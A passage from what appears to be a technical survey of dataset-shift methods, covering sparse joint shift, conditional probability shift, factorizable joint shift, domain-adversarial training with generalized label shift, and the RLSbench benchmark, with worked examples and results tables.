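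Age and education influence employment and income, so the tasks are not clearly anticausal, and there was no strong reason to expect label shift in these data. Allowing some features to shift with the label seems to have reduced the error, but that isn't evidence that the remaining features kept their distributions. Labels were available for every state and year, so those distributions could have been compared directly. The experiments also measured changes in accuracy, which can be estimated closely even when the estimated class proportions are wrong, because errors in different groups can cancel.

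### Tasche's analysis

Tasche (2023) examined the theory behind SEES in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* and proved that if SJS holds for one set of features, it holds for every set that contains it. For example, if only the state shifted with churn, SJS also holds for state and age together. Label shift is SJS with an empty set of features, so it implies SJS for any set.

An analyst who is unsure whether age also shifted can therefore include it without making the assumption false. But including it leaves fewer features to distinguish the classes and fewer customers in each combination of state and age. The result also weakens SEES's explanations, because a set of features that satisfies SJS may include some that didn't shift.

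Tasche generalizes the correction of individual predictions as well. If SJS holds for x_I, then

q(y|x) is proportional to p(y|x) × q(y|x_I) / p(y|x_I)

Ordinary label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, but this formula uses a separate factor for each value of the shifted features. In the churn example, the odds of leaving are multiplied by 2.67 in state A and by 0.44 in state B. For a complaining customer in state B, the source odds of 1 to 2 become 2 to 9, which gives the correct probability of 18%.

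The new rates q(y|x_I) come from a conditional version of the adjusted count, like the separate calculation for each state. If the shifted features are known, there are no other sets to rule out, and the remaining features only have to distinguish the classes at each value of the shifted ones. State and complaints were therefore enough once the company knew that the state had shifted. Tasche's simplified condition for two classes seems to require a distinction only at some values, which is not enough. If leavers and stayers in state B complained equally often, the company could estimate churn in state A but not in state B.

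SJS and covariate shift can both be true, as Tasche shows by changing the numbers in an example that Chen and colleagues had used to distinguish them. Without target labels, an analyst can pool the classes and check whether the distribution of the remaining features given the shifted ones is the same in the source and target data. If it is, and the remaining features distinguish the classes, then SJS and covariate shift either both hold or both fail. An analyst who believes that one of them holds can then use the simpler covariate-shift method. In the churn example, the share of customers in state A who complain rose from 24% to 38%, so the two assumptions can't both be true.

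Tasche also finds problems in how SEES selects the shifted features. SEES-c selects the set with the best penalized fit, but a good fit doesn't show that a set is right. Covariate shift, for example, can fit any target inputs exactly if they also occur in the source. SEES-d scores each candidate set on a different collection of tables, so the scores aren't strictly comparable unless the shift is exactly an SJS. SEES-d could therefore select the wrong set when the shift is only approximately an SJS, as it would be in the census data. Tasche suggests using larger sets of features but doesn't test this on data.

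### Related assumptions

Other researchers have proposed assumptions that also allow the inputs to change along with the class proportions. The next table compares them with SJS.

| Assumption | What stays fixed | Whether unlabeled data determine the class proportions | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse joint shift | Remaining features, given the class and the shifted features | Yes, if the remaining features distinguish the classes under every rival choice of shifted features | No permitted choice of shifted features can reproduce the target inputs |
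| Conditional probability shift | Remaining features, given the class and features chosen in advance | Yes, if the remaining features distinguish the classes in every group | In some group, the target inputs are not a mixture of the source classes |
| Factorizable joint shift | The ratio between the odds of a class at any two inputs | No, unless the analyst adds a constraint | Labeled target cases show that the odds changed by different factors at different inputs |
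| Label shift over class and attribute | Inputs, given the class and a nuisance attribute | Yes, if the inputs distinguish every combination of class and attribute | The target inputs are not a mixture of the source combinations |

A look-alike condition can escape every check in the last column that doesn't use target labels.

### Conditional probability shift

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, focus on the cases of SJS that require a correction. If only the distribution of the shifted features z changes and p(y|z) stays the same, the old predictions remain valid. The conditional probability shift they define therefore requires p(y|z) to change while the remaining features keep their distribution given y and z. The analyst chooses z in advance.

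They illustrate it with a disease whose rate rises from 40% to 50% among people over 40 and falls from 20% to 10% among younger people. If the two age groups are the same size, the overall prevalence stays at 30%. A method that adjusts only for a change in overall prevalence has nothing to correct, even though the probability of disease has changed for nearly every patient.

Their estimator models the disease rate in the target as a logistic function of z. It starts from a guess, uses the conditional correction to calculate each target patient's probability of disease, refits the logistic function to these probabilities, and repeats. Each round fits the target data at least as well as the last, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best. With several features in z, the estimate can also be wrong because the true rates don't follow a logistic curve.

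Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested the method on MIMIC, a database of intensive care records, with 33,166 patients and 308 features. They sampled the source so that a disease was equally common in patients under and over 60, then raised its rate among the older patients in the target. The next table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when that rate rose by 70 percentage points. All methods used logistic regression as the classifier.

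| Disease rate in source | Rates in target, younger and older | No correction | Label shift, confusion matrix | Label shift, maximum likelihood | SEES | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% and 75% | 50.8% | 61.2% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 10% and 80% | 52.4% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 20% and 90% | 58.2% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 85.5% | 84.5% |

The label-shift methods do much worse because they can't give the two age groups different corrections. But shifts this large make age an excellent predictor. If the age groups are about the same size, predicting disease for everyone over 60 would give a balanced accuracy of 85% to 86%. When the rate rose by only 30 points, the new method scored between 61% and 65%, whereas age alone would give 67% to 73%. The method therefore recovered only part of the change in age-specific rates, even though the sampling guaranteed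 that its assumption held.

When the classifier was a neural network, SEES usually had slightly better balanced accuracy, while the new method's probabilities were usually closer to those of a model trained on target labels. With logistic regression, the new method took 91 seconds, SEES took 429, and maximum likelihood under label shift took about a tenth of a second. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how to choose z from data and how much small violations of the assumption matter.

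### Factorizable joint shift

Factorizable joint shift assumes that the weight function is a product, w(x, y) = u(x) v(y). Label shift is the case where u is constant, and covariate shift is the case where v is constant. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) builds on an observation by Dong and colleagues that any such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, a clinic might see more disease in winter (label shift) and then start testing only people with a recorded symptom (covariate shift).

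With two classes, the assumption means that the odds of the positive class change by the same factor at every input. The churn example violates it, because the odds changed by a factor of 2.67 in state A and 0.44 in state B, but discovering this requires labels.

Unlabeled target data are consistent with any factor by which the odds of a positive label at each input may have changed from the source. In the screening program, source prevalence was 5%, sensitivity and specificity were 90%, and the positive rate in the target was 26%. If the odds stay the same, as under covariate shift, the target prevalence is 8.8%. If they rise by a factor of 4.75, as under label shift, it is 20%. Other factors give every other prevalence between 0 and 100%, and all of them reproduce the observed positive rate. Using full scores or more features doesn't help, because multiplying the odds at each input by any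 factor leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, concludes that sparse joint shift (SJS) is suitable for estimating class proportions, but that factorizable joint shift is unsuitable unless the analyst adds constraints. Tasche (2026) adds the constraint that the covariate-shift step leaves the class proportions unchanged. The estimated proportions then equal the maximum likelihood estimates under label shift, provided none of them is zero, and the covariate-shift step accounts for whatever label shift can't explain in the target inputs.

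The resulting fit is exact, but the estimate is no more reliable. In the screening example with three score bands, true prevalence was 10% and maximum likelihood gave 15.5%. Constrained factorizable joint shift gives the same estimate but removes the mismatch between score bands, which the analyst would otherwise have seen as a warning. Anyone who uses it should keep the mixture test result from before the covariate-shift step.

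Tasche's paper also covers labels that are continuous quantities, such as the size of an insurance claim. One example assumes label shift and estimates the whole distribution of such a label from a single yes-or-no feature. Three starting guesses led to clearly different label distributions, though all three reproduced the feature's target share of 40% almost perfectly. Data on a feature with only two values can't determine a distribution over infinitely many label values, even if label shift holds.

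### Label shift over the class and a nuisance attribute

SJS and conditional probability shift require the shifted features to be recorded in the target. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) considers an attribute that is recorded only in the source. For example, a chest X-ray model may infer a patient's sex from the image. If pneumonia becomes more common among men, label shift fails when pneumonia is the only label. It can still hold when the four combinations of sex and pneumonia status are the labels, if images within each combination look the same as before.

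The analyst can then treat the combinations as classes and estimate their proportions with any label-shift method. Sun and colleagues use maximum likelihood with calibrated probabilities, correct the model's predictions with the new proportions, and sum over the attribute to get the probability of disease. This resembles the earlier use of severe and mild disease as separate classes.

The four combinations of label and attribute have three unknown proportions, and to estimate them the model must also predict the attribute from the image. If it does this poorly, small violations can cause large errors, as they did for the two similar kinds of pneumonia. The extra classes also make the assumption harder to refute, because mixtures of four components can match more target distributions than mixtures of two can.

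Sun and colleagues varied the correlation between class and attribute in the target data, using CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and a colored version of the MNIST digits. An uncorrected model became less accurate as the correlation moved away from its source value. Models trained to ignore the attribute performed about equally well at every correlation. The corrected models did better than those, especially when the correlation was strongly positive or negative, because the attribute then helped predict the class.

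Sun and colleagues warn that the method is unlikely to help with image changes that the class and attribute don't explain, such as those caused by a new scanner. They also acknowledge that some applications restrict or forbid using attributes such as sex in predictions.

A hospital often knows what share of its patients are men, even if the image files don't record each patient's sex, and can check the estimate against that share. If the estimated proportions of the four combinations imply that 70% of patients are men but the admission records show 50%, either the assumption is false or the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

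## Learned representations meant to restore label shift

When a new scanner changes every image, the recorded attributes may not describe the change well enough to correct for it. Another approach is to train a neural network to turn each image x into a list of numbers, z = g(x), that doesn't depend on the scanner. If z has the same distribution within each class in the source and the target, the label-shift correction works for z even though it fails for x. But the target data has no labels, so the most common training methods compare the source and the target as a whole instead of class by class.

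### Domain-adversarial training

The best-known of these methods is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016. It has a feature network g that produces z, a classifier that predicts the class from z, and a discriminator that predicts from z whether a case came from the source or the target. Training repeats three steps.

1. Compute the features of a batch of labelled source cases and a batch of unlabelled target cases.
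2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates source from target better.
3. Adjust the feature network so that the discriminator does worse, while adjusting it and the classifier so that they classify the source cases correctly.

If training succeeds, the features have the same overall distribution in both datasets, p(z) = q(z), and the discriminator does no better than chance. The CDAN variant gives the discriminator the features multiplied by the predicted class probabilities. The JAN variant replaces the discriminator with a kernel distance similar to the MMD.

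Matching the distributions of source and target features is meant to let a classifier that works on the source also work on the target, which is impossible if the class proportions differ. Suppose half of source patients are diseased, but only 10% of target patients are. If the features match perfectly and the classifier makes no errors on the source, it flags 50% of patients in both groups. At least 40 of every 100 target patients are then healthy but flagged as diseased.

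Allowing some source errors doesn't solve the problem. If the classifier flags the same share r of both datasets, its error rate is at least |r − 0.5| in the source and |r − 0.1| in the target, so the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. The prevalence estimate is also wrong, because when the classifier flags 50% of both datasets, the adjusted count is still 50%, although the target's true prevalence is 10%. Matching the features removes the evidence that prevalence has changed, as aligning the scores of two mammography machines did.

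Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound for two classes. Let D be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the class proportions differ at least as much as the features do,

source error + target error ≥ ½ [√D(p(y), q(y)) − √D(p(z), q(z))]²

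In the example, the divergence between the class proportions is 0.147 and the divergence between the features is zero, so the errors must add up to at least 7.3 points. The simpler argument above gives 40 points, so this bound is very loose here, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge it can be. The bound holds for any amount of data, and using separate feature networks for the source and the target doesn't avoid it.

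They also trained DANN to transfer between three digit datasets: MNIST, USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (house numbers). Target accuracy rose quickly for about the first ten iterations and then declined. Source accuracy kept rising, so someone monitoring only that would have trained for too long.

### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN. They then proposed a different goal for the features. A representation z = g(x) satisfies generalized label shift, or GLS, if

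q(z|y) = p(z|y) for every class y

If g leaves the input unchanged, the condition is ordinary label shift. In their example of a useful g, g extracts the outline of a handwritten digit, since the outlines of a 7 may look alike in two collections even when the images differ. The "weak prior shift" of Vaz and colleagues is the same condition where z is a single score.

GLS is easy to satisfy. If g gives every patient the value 0, then z has the same distribution in every class and both datasets, so GLS holds for any source and target. But this representation can't distinguish the classes, and its confusion matrix has no inverse. A perfect classifier also satisfies GLS, because its output is always "diseased" for diseased patients and "healthy" for healthy ones. So if the input fully determines the class by the same rule in both datasets, an accurate representation that satisfies GLS exists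 no matter how much the images have changed.

We therefore learn almost nothing about the data from knowing that GLS holds for some representation. The useful claim is that a particular trained network satisfies GLS and is also accurate on the target.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues show what GLS would guarantee for such a network. For k classes,

|source error − target error| ≤ B × Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)| + 2(k − 1)Δ

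Here B is the classifier's error rate in its worst source class. Δ is the largest difference between source and target in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. When GLS holds, Δ is zero and the source and target errors add up to at most 2B.

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in the balanced source, so its source error is 7.5%. If GLS holds, its error at 10% prevalence is 5.5%. The difference is 2 points, and the bound is 0.10 × 0.8, or 8 points. If specificity instead falls to 85% in the target, the error is 14.5% and the bound rises to 28 points. The bound soon becomes useless as the number of classes grows. With 65 classes, a Δ of one percentage point adds 128 points to the bound, which is more than the largest possible error.

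### Matching the reweighted source

Without target labels, nobody can calculate Δ or compare q(z|y) with p(z|y). But GLS has a consequence that unlabelled data can contradict. With the class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y), it implies

q(z) = Σ_y w(y) p(z, y)

This is the mixture condition applied to the features. It corrects DANN's goal, because the target features should match the source features only after the source classes are reweighted to the target's proportions.

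Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose the feature space divides into one region per class, and every case in both source and target lies in the region of its own class. Within the region for class y, the target density is then q(y) q(z|y) and the reweighted source density is q(y) p(z|y). If these match, so do q(z|y) and p(z|y), and GLS holds.

The trouble is that this clustering condition refers to the true classes of the target cases. If it holds, a classifier that reads off the region makes no errors on the target, which is what the analyst wanted to find out. A more general version of the theorem allows errors, but the unknown target error is part of its bound:

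largest difference within a class ≤ [w_max × source error + target error + √(8D)] / γ

The difference is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. D is the divergence that remains after reweighting, w_max is the largest weight, and γ is the share of the rarest class in the target. In the example, w_max is 1.8 and γ is 0.1. If the source error is 2% and the target error is 5%, the bound is 0.86 even with a perfect match (D = 0), so it hardly limits how much the diseased patients' features could differ between source and target.

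### Importance-weighted adversarial adaptation

The weights come from the equation C w = μ of the black-box estimator, with the classifier's predictions now based on z. Because inverting C is unstable, Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve a quadratic program instead:

minimize ½‖μ − C w‖², with every w(y) ≥ 0 and Σ_y w(y) p(y) = 1

Like clipping, this always gives possible class proportions and so hides a warning such as the 112% for the breast-mass images.

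The algorithm starts with every weight at 1. During each pass through the data, it trains the networks with the current weights and accumulates C and μ from the predicted probabilities. It then solves the quadratic program for new weights and averages them with the old ones. The discriminator's loss counts each source case in proportion to the weight of its class, while the classifier's loss counts every class equally to keep B small. Applying the algorithm to DANN, CDAN and JAN gives IWDAN, IWCDAN and IWJAN, where IW stands for "importance-weighted".

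They tested the algorithms on 21 standard transfer tasks. Two were between MNIST and USPS digits, and VisDA went from synthetic images to real photographs. The others used pictures of everyday objects from different sources, with 31 classes in Office-31 and 65 in Office-Home. The classes in these datasets are fairly balanced, so they also created versions that kept only 30% of the source cases in the first half of the classes. The table shows the average gain in target accuracy from the weights, in percentage points.

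| Tasks | IWDAN over DANN, original data | IWDAN over DANN, reduced source classes | IWCDAN over CDAN, original data | IWCDAN over CDAN, reduced source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.8 | 9.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| VisDA | 1.6 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Office-31 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Office-Home | 2.7 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

On Office-Home with reduced classes, DANN reached 51.8%, hardly better than the 51.3% of a network with no adaptation. IWDAN reached 57.6%, and a version with the true weights reached 60.9%, so errors in the estimated weights still lowered accuracy by about three points. On 100 other digit-recognition tasks with randomly reduced classes, IWDAN beat DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in class proportions.

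Most of the improvement came from reweighting the discriminator's loss. On the digits with reduced classes, DANN had an accuracy of 83.2%. With the true weights, reweighting only the classifier's loss raised it to 84.5%, while reweighting only the discriminator's loss raised it to 94.4%. This supports the explanation that unweighted matching causes the damage. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also found that DANN merged classes that were more common in the target with classes that were rarer there.

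These experiments are more realistic than those that only resample one dataset, since synthetic images and photographs of the same object look different. But the reported accuracies come from the best pass of each training run, chosen with target labels, so a user without those labels should expect lower accuracy. This choice doesn't explain the gains over DANN, because it favors DANN, whose accuracy falls later in training. The weights also never fully converged to the true ones, and the main results concern accuracy, not estimated class proportions.

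### Swapped and blended classes

Low source error and a good match are both observable, but neither shows that the right classes have matched. Suppose z takes only two values, A and B. Half the source patients are diseased, all at A, and the other half are healthy, all at B. Of 100 target patients, 10 are diseased and 90 are healthy. Three networks could place them as follows.

| Network | Target patients at A | Target patients at B | Estimated prevalence | Target accuracy |
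|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 diseased | 90 healthy | 10% | 100% |
| Blended | 10 diseased, 40 healthy | 50 healthy | 50% | 60% |
| Swapped | 90 healthy | 10 diseased | 90% | 0% |

All three networks classify the source perfectly, and for each one the quadratic program finds weights that make the reweighted source match the target exactly. Neither the discriminator nor a mixture test on z could tell the networks apart. The patients are the same in all three cases and the error comes from training, unlike in the earlier look-alike example, where the classifier was fixed and different patients could have produced the same data.

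Repeating the weight estimate doesn't help. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the quadratic program returns those weights. They present this as a stability result and note that it doesn't imply convergence to the true weights. All three networks in the table are therefore stable. The blended network has weights of 1, the algorithm's starting values.

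A single function can produce such a swap if source and target inputs differ. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number x. In the source, x lies between −1 and 0, and the upper half belongs to class 1. In the target, x lies between 1 and 2, and the lower half belongs to class 1. A network that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones spreads both datasets evenly between 0 and 1, but class 1 is now in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. For any classifier that uses these features, the source and target error rates add up to 100%, although a simple rule on the original x (class 1 between −0.5 and 1.5) makes no errors.

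If the target images had come from the same scanner as the source images, accuracy on the source would largely prevent a swap, because healthy patients' images would look similar in both sets. The risk is greatest when the images have changed a lot, which is also when a learned representation seems most useful. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that adaptation is impossible when source and target inputs don't overlap, unless the analyst assumes more than the existence of a good invariant representation.

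A complete swap is an extreme case, but partial blending happens in practice, as the merged classes in DANN show. A good match after training is therefore not evidence for GLS, since training has already minimized the difference that the test measures. A mixture test on scores from a classifier that never saw target data is more informative, though it still misses look-alike conditions. Comparing prevalence estimates across training runs with different random starts, like comparing them across several classifiers, can reveal an error but can't rule one out.

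### Using several labelled sources

We can check class-wise alignment between two datasets if both have labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, therefore use several labelled sources, such as different hospitals, and look for features whose distribution within each class is the same across them. Their method estimates the target class weights with a classifier that uses these features. It then retrains the features and classifier on the reweighted sources, still requiring the feature distribution within each class to match across sources.

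This prevents swaps between the sources, but not between the sources and the target. Wu and colleagues' bound on the target error still contains the largest difference between source and target within a class. Their bound on the error in the weights also contains this difference, multiplied by a number that is larger when C is close to singular. They need further assumptions about how the data are generated to bound the difference from the sources alone. For example, if all the source hospitals use one manufacturer's scanners, their agreement is weak evidence about a hospital that uses a different manufacturer's scanners.

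When the features do carry over, they can help detect failures in other networks. Suppose a classifier based on them has a target error of 8%, and a DANN disagrees with it on 40% of target cases. The DANN must then be wrong on at least 32% of target cases, since the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong. To detect such failures, Wu and colleagues derive lower bounds on target error that need no target labels. Their method may, however, discard useful features that differ between the sources. They doubt that the algorithms of Tachet des Combes and colleagues reliably find features that satisfy GLS.

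### The 2024 critique

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, argue that no invariant representation can correct a dataset shift by itself if the class proportions have changed. With two classes, if z keeps its distribution within each class and prevalence changes from p to q, then

q(z) − p(z) = (q − p) × [p(z|diseased) − p(z|healthy)]

This is zero only if prevalence is unchanged or the features can't distinguish the classes. A useful representation therefore can't match the source and target both overall and within each class. Their more general result is that no g can make the joint distributions of z and y equal, because g changes the inputs but not the class proportions.

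The practical importance depends on how much the classes overlap in z. If they don't overlap, a classifier can be perfect at any prevalence, an exception Luo and Ren acknowledge. If they do, each patient's probability still needs the usual correction for the new prevalence, even when the features satisfy GLS.

The critique therefore applies to methods that only align features. It supports GLS with reweighting, which Luo and Ren call both sufficient and necessary. No direct reply seems to have appeared, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues have little need for one, since their algorithms already reweight the source. But "sufficient" here means the correction works if the features satisfy GLS and the weights are right, and unlabelled data cannot establish either condition.

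Luo and Ren's own algorithm has the same difficulty. It uses the classifier's predictions as labels for the target cases, then compares the features within each class. For the swapped network in the table, every predicted label is wrong, yet the features would match perfectly in this comparison. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that such labels may come from miscalibrated probabilities, so that errors accumulate during training.

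The experiments suggest that class-wise alignment matters more than the weights. On Office-Home with reduced source classes, aligning the features within each predicted class gave an average accuracy of 64.9%, and adding the weights raised it to 65.9%. In another experiment, Luo and Ren varied how many source cases they removed. They identify the data as VisDA in the text but as Office-Home in the table's caption. The results below are averages over nine levels of removal.

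| Correction | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class weights only | 57.5% |
| Overall feature alignment | 57.4% |
| Class-wise feature alignment | 69.9% |
| Class-wise alignment and weights | 71.4% |

The weights added 1.1 points where class proportions differed most and 1.4 points where they differed least. These results support using the weights, but they don't show that the benefit grows with the amount of label shift, as it should if changed proportions were the main remaining problem.

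### Alternatives from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has partly moved away from learning the features and weights together. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) argues that modelling both shifts at once through a hidden representation makes identifiability doubtful, a problem the three networks in the table illustrate. It instead keeps ordinary label shift as its basic assumption and allows a fraction of the source datasets to be arbitrarily corrupted. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets p(x|y) change, but only in ways that a chosen class of functions can describe. If that class contains only the constant 1, the assumption reduces to label shift. GLS is still a reference point, and *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes its guarantees among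 the theoretical results for methods that learn representations.

Tasche's 2026 paper suggests that the learned representation may be unnecessary. Suppose z keeps all the information in x about the class, in both the source and the target. GLS then implies factorizable joint shift with the constraint described earlier, and the maximum-likelihood method for label shift can estimate the class proportions from the original inputs. For example, if image brightness varies but carries no information about disease in either dataset, a source classifier that ignores brightness already provides a suitable z, so adversarial training would not help and could blend classes.

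This shortcut requires z to keep all the relevant information in the target. A feature that was uninformative in the source may have become informative in the target, and nobody can check this condition without target labels. The shortcut also requires that every kind of input in the target can occur in the source. A new mix of familiar scanners can meet that requirement, but a transfer from synthetic images to photographs, one of the cases that motivated GLS, does not.

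## A benchmark in which class proportions and class-conditional inputs both change

Most experiments so far changed either the class proportions or the inputs within each class. In deployment both usually change, and methods that handle one change can fail when both occur. Garg and colleagues built RLSbench (2023) to measure this on a large scale. They had found that most academic benchmarks for domain adaptation have nearly the same class proportions in source and target. In FMoW, a collection of satellite images, for example, the original difference is small. Researchers who tuned their methods on such data implicitly built in the assumption that class proportions stay the same.

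Published comparisons were also hard to combine. Some papers reported accuracy averaged over classes, and others reported accuracy over all target cases. Many left out the simplest baseline, an ordinary classifier with a label-shift correction, and some chose their final model using target labels.

### Relaxed label shift

Garg and colleagues call their setting relaxed label shift. The class proportions may change in any way, as long as every target class also occurs in the source, and the inputs within each class may change by a limited amount:

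max over y of D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

D is some measure of the distance between two distributions. If ε is zero, this is ordinary label shift.

They concede that the bound is hard to verify with finite samples, and that nobody has a rigorous account of how such limited changes arise in practice. One difficulty is the choice of D. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It is convenient in theory because sensitivity (s) and the false positive rate (f) can each change by at most ε, so the adjusted count is off by at most ε/(s − f). In the screening program, an ε of 0.05 allows an error of about 6 percentage points.

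Comparing frequencies doesn't work for measuring this distance on images. Two samples of X-rays contain no identical images, so the comparison gives the maximum distance of 1 even if both samples come from the same hospital. Measuring the distance within a class also requires target labels. Even a small ε can still allow a large error in estimated prevalence. The look-alike condition, which made a prevalence of 10% look like 20%, changes the inputs of healthy people by a total variation distance of at most 0.11.

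The theoretical results are more favorable if D is the Hellinger distance. A lemma in Lecestre's analysis implies that when no class has moved by more than ε, the distribution of target inputs is within ε of a mixture of the old classes at the true new proportions. Combined with his bound for maximum likelihood, this means that with unlimited target data the error in the estimated proportions is at most a constant times ε, so small violations cause small errors. The constants are again far too large to give a usable number.

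### Datasets and simulated proportions

RLSbench uses example datasets instead of setting a value for ε, the limit on how much the inputs within each class may change. It has 14 datasets, each with several domains, such as different hospitals or image styles.

| Data | Datasets | What the model classifies |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR10, CIFAR100, Office-Home, DomainNet, VisDA | Everyday objects and animals |
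| Images | Entity13, Entity30, Living17, Nonliving26 | Broad categories made of subtypes |
| Images | Camelyon, FMoW | Tissue from lymph nodes, satellite views |
| Language | CivilComments | Online comments, as toxic or not |
| Tables | Retiring Adults, Mimic Readmissions | Census records, hospital readmissions |

These give 56 natural source-target pairs. Garg and colleagues then resampled the targets to change their class proportions, bringing the total to 560 pairs, ten for each natural one.

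The benchmark draws the new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to 100%. Its parameter α controls how uneven the shares are. Suppose a target has ten equally common classes and each gets the same α. With α = 10, a class typically ends up between 7% and 13%. With α = 0.5, nearly a quarter of the classes fall below 1%, and a few large classes make up most of the sample. The benchmark uses α = 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, along with the unaltered proportions.

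The four datasets of broad categories contain subpopulation shift, in which the source and target have the same classes but different subtypes. For example, a network might learn "bear" from brown and black bears and then be tested on polar bears and sloth bears. This is an extreme form of the mild-and-severe problem, because none of the old subtypes remain. Suppose developers had validated the diagnostic test from the severity example only on severe cases, where it catches 95%, and a clinic then used it only on mild cases, where it catches 60%. With a specificity of 90%, the adjusted count would estimate the prevalence at about 12% when it is actually 20%.

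Since no polar bear is a brown bear, the total variation distance within the class is close to its maximum of 1. The benchmark therefore includes changes that are large by that measure. Its results show how methods perform on this particular collection of changes, but not how error grows with ε.

### Adaptation methods and the two-step correction

Garg and colleagues compared 13 adaptation methods and trained more than 30,000 models. One group of methods aligns the features of source and target, and includes DANN, its conditional variant CDANN and the importance-weighted versions of both. Self-training methods use the network's own predictions as labels for target cases. FixMatch, for instance, takes a confident prediction on a lightly altered image and trains the network to make the same prediction on a heavily altered copy. The last group makes smaller adjustments to a trained network.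 BN-adapt recomputes the averages and variances used to normalize the network's features, and TENT also tunes the normalization to make predictions on target cases more confident.

To these methods they added a correction in two steps.

1. During training, sample the source so that every class is equally common. Do the same with the target, using the network's current predictions in place of the missing labels.
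2. After training, estimate the target proportions with a label-shift method, such as the confusion-matrix method or maximum likelihood, and reweight the classifier's probabilities.

The first step addresses the conflict from the last section, that aligning features forces errors if the class proportions differ. How well it works depends on how accurate the classifier's predictions are. Suppose half of the source patients and 10% of the target patients are diseased, and the current classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of 100 target patients, it flags 18, of whom 9 are diseased, and clears 82, of whom 1 is diseased. A sample with equal numbers of flagged and cleared patients is then about 26% diseased, which reduces the gap to the source from 40 percentage points to 24. If the specificity were 98%, the sample would be about 42% diseased.

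The second step is the usual label-shift correction, except that it starts from equal class proportions because the classifier trained on balanced classes.

Both steps are based on the idea of label shift, but neither requires label shift to hold exactly. They are tested on so many pairs to find out whether they help when it fails.

### Results by type of data

Without the correction, most adaptation methods lost their advantage as the source and target class proportions diverged, and they often did worse than a classifier trained without target data. The correction often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they stayed the same.

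The averages over all pairs differ by type of data. "Unadapted" in the table means a classifier trained only on source data.

| Data | Approximate range of average accuracy | Uncorrected methods that did worse than the unadapted classifier | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 60% to 72% | DANN, CDANN and both importance-weighted versions | CDANN with both steps |
| Language | 86% to 94% | DANN | Unadapted classifier with reweighting |
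| Images | 55% to 80% | CORAL and SENTRY | FixMatch with both steps |

For images, the baseline is an unadapted classifier trained on randomly altered copies of the source images. This training is itself a good way to prepare a classifier for new conditions.

On tabular data, every method that aligns features made results worse unless Garg and colleagues corrected it. The unadapted classifier with only reweighting ranked second on tabular data and first on language data. This is the simplest form of Lipton and colleagues' method, and it needs no retraining. For patient records or text, it is therefore worth comparing a more elaborate method with this one before adopting it. The evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, though, because the benchmark has only two tabular datasets and one language dataset.

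Adaptation helped more on images, and a good self-training method clearly beat reweighting alone. A plausible reason is that photographs and drawings of the same object differ so much that a source classifier makes many mistakes whatever the class proportions, and reweighting can't fix the features that cause those mistakes.

The correction didn't always help on images either. NoisyStudent, another self-training method, had a slightly higher average without it, and so did the unadapted classifier trained without altered copies. Garg and colleagues found that no method was consistently best. Resampling often helped every adaptation method, while the benefit of reweighting depended on the method and on how much the class proportions had changed.

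Methods designed for changed class proportions did surprisingly badly. DANN and CDANN with the two-step correction beat the importance-weighted versions on all three types of data. On images, even plain DANN had a higher average than its importance-weighted version, which is somewhat at odds with the gains that Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported. The importance-weighted methods estimate the class weights repeatedly while the features are still changing, so early errors can affect later training. The two-step correction estimates the weights only at the end, which may explain part of the difference.

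Garg and colleagues also checked how accurately they could estimate the target proportions from each network's outputs. On images and tables, adapted networks often gave better estimates than the unadapted classifier. On language, adaptation did not generally improve the estimates. Better features can help by separating the classes more clearly and by making the error rates on the source a better guide to those on the target. But the improvement is an average over many pairs, and adaptation can also make an estimate worse without any visible sign, as the blended and swapped networks in the last section show.

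For a hospital, the results for pathology and readmissions matter most. The average for tables combines readmissions with census records, and the average for images combines lymph-node tissue with drawings and household objects, so neither average predicts the accuracy a hospital would get.

### Choosing when to stop training

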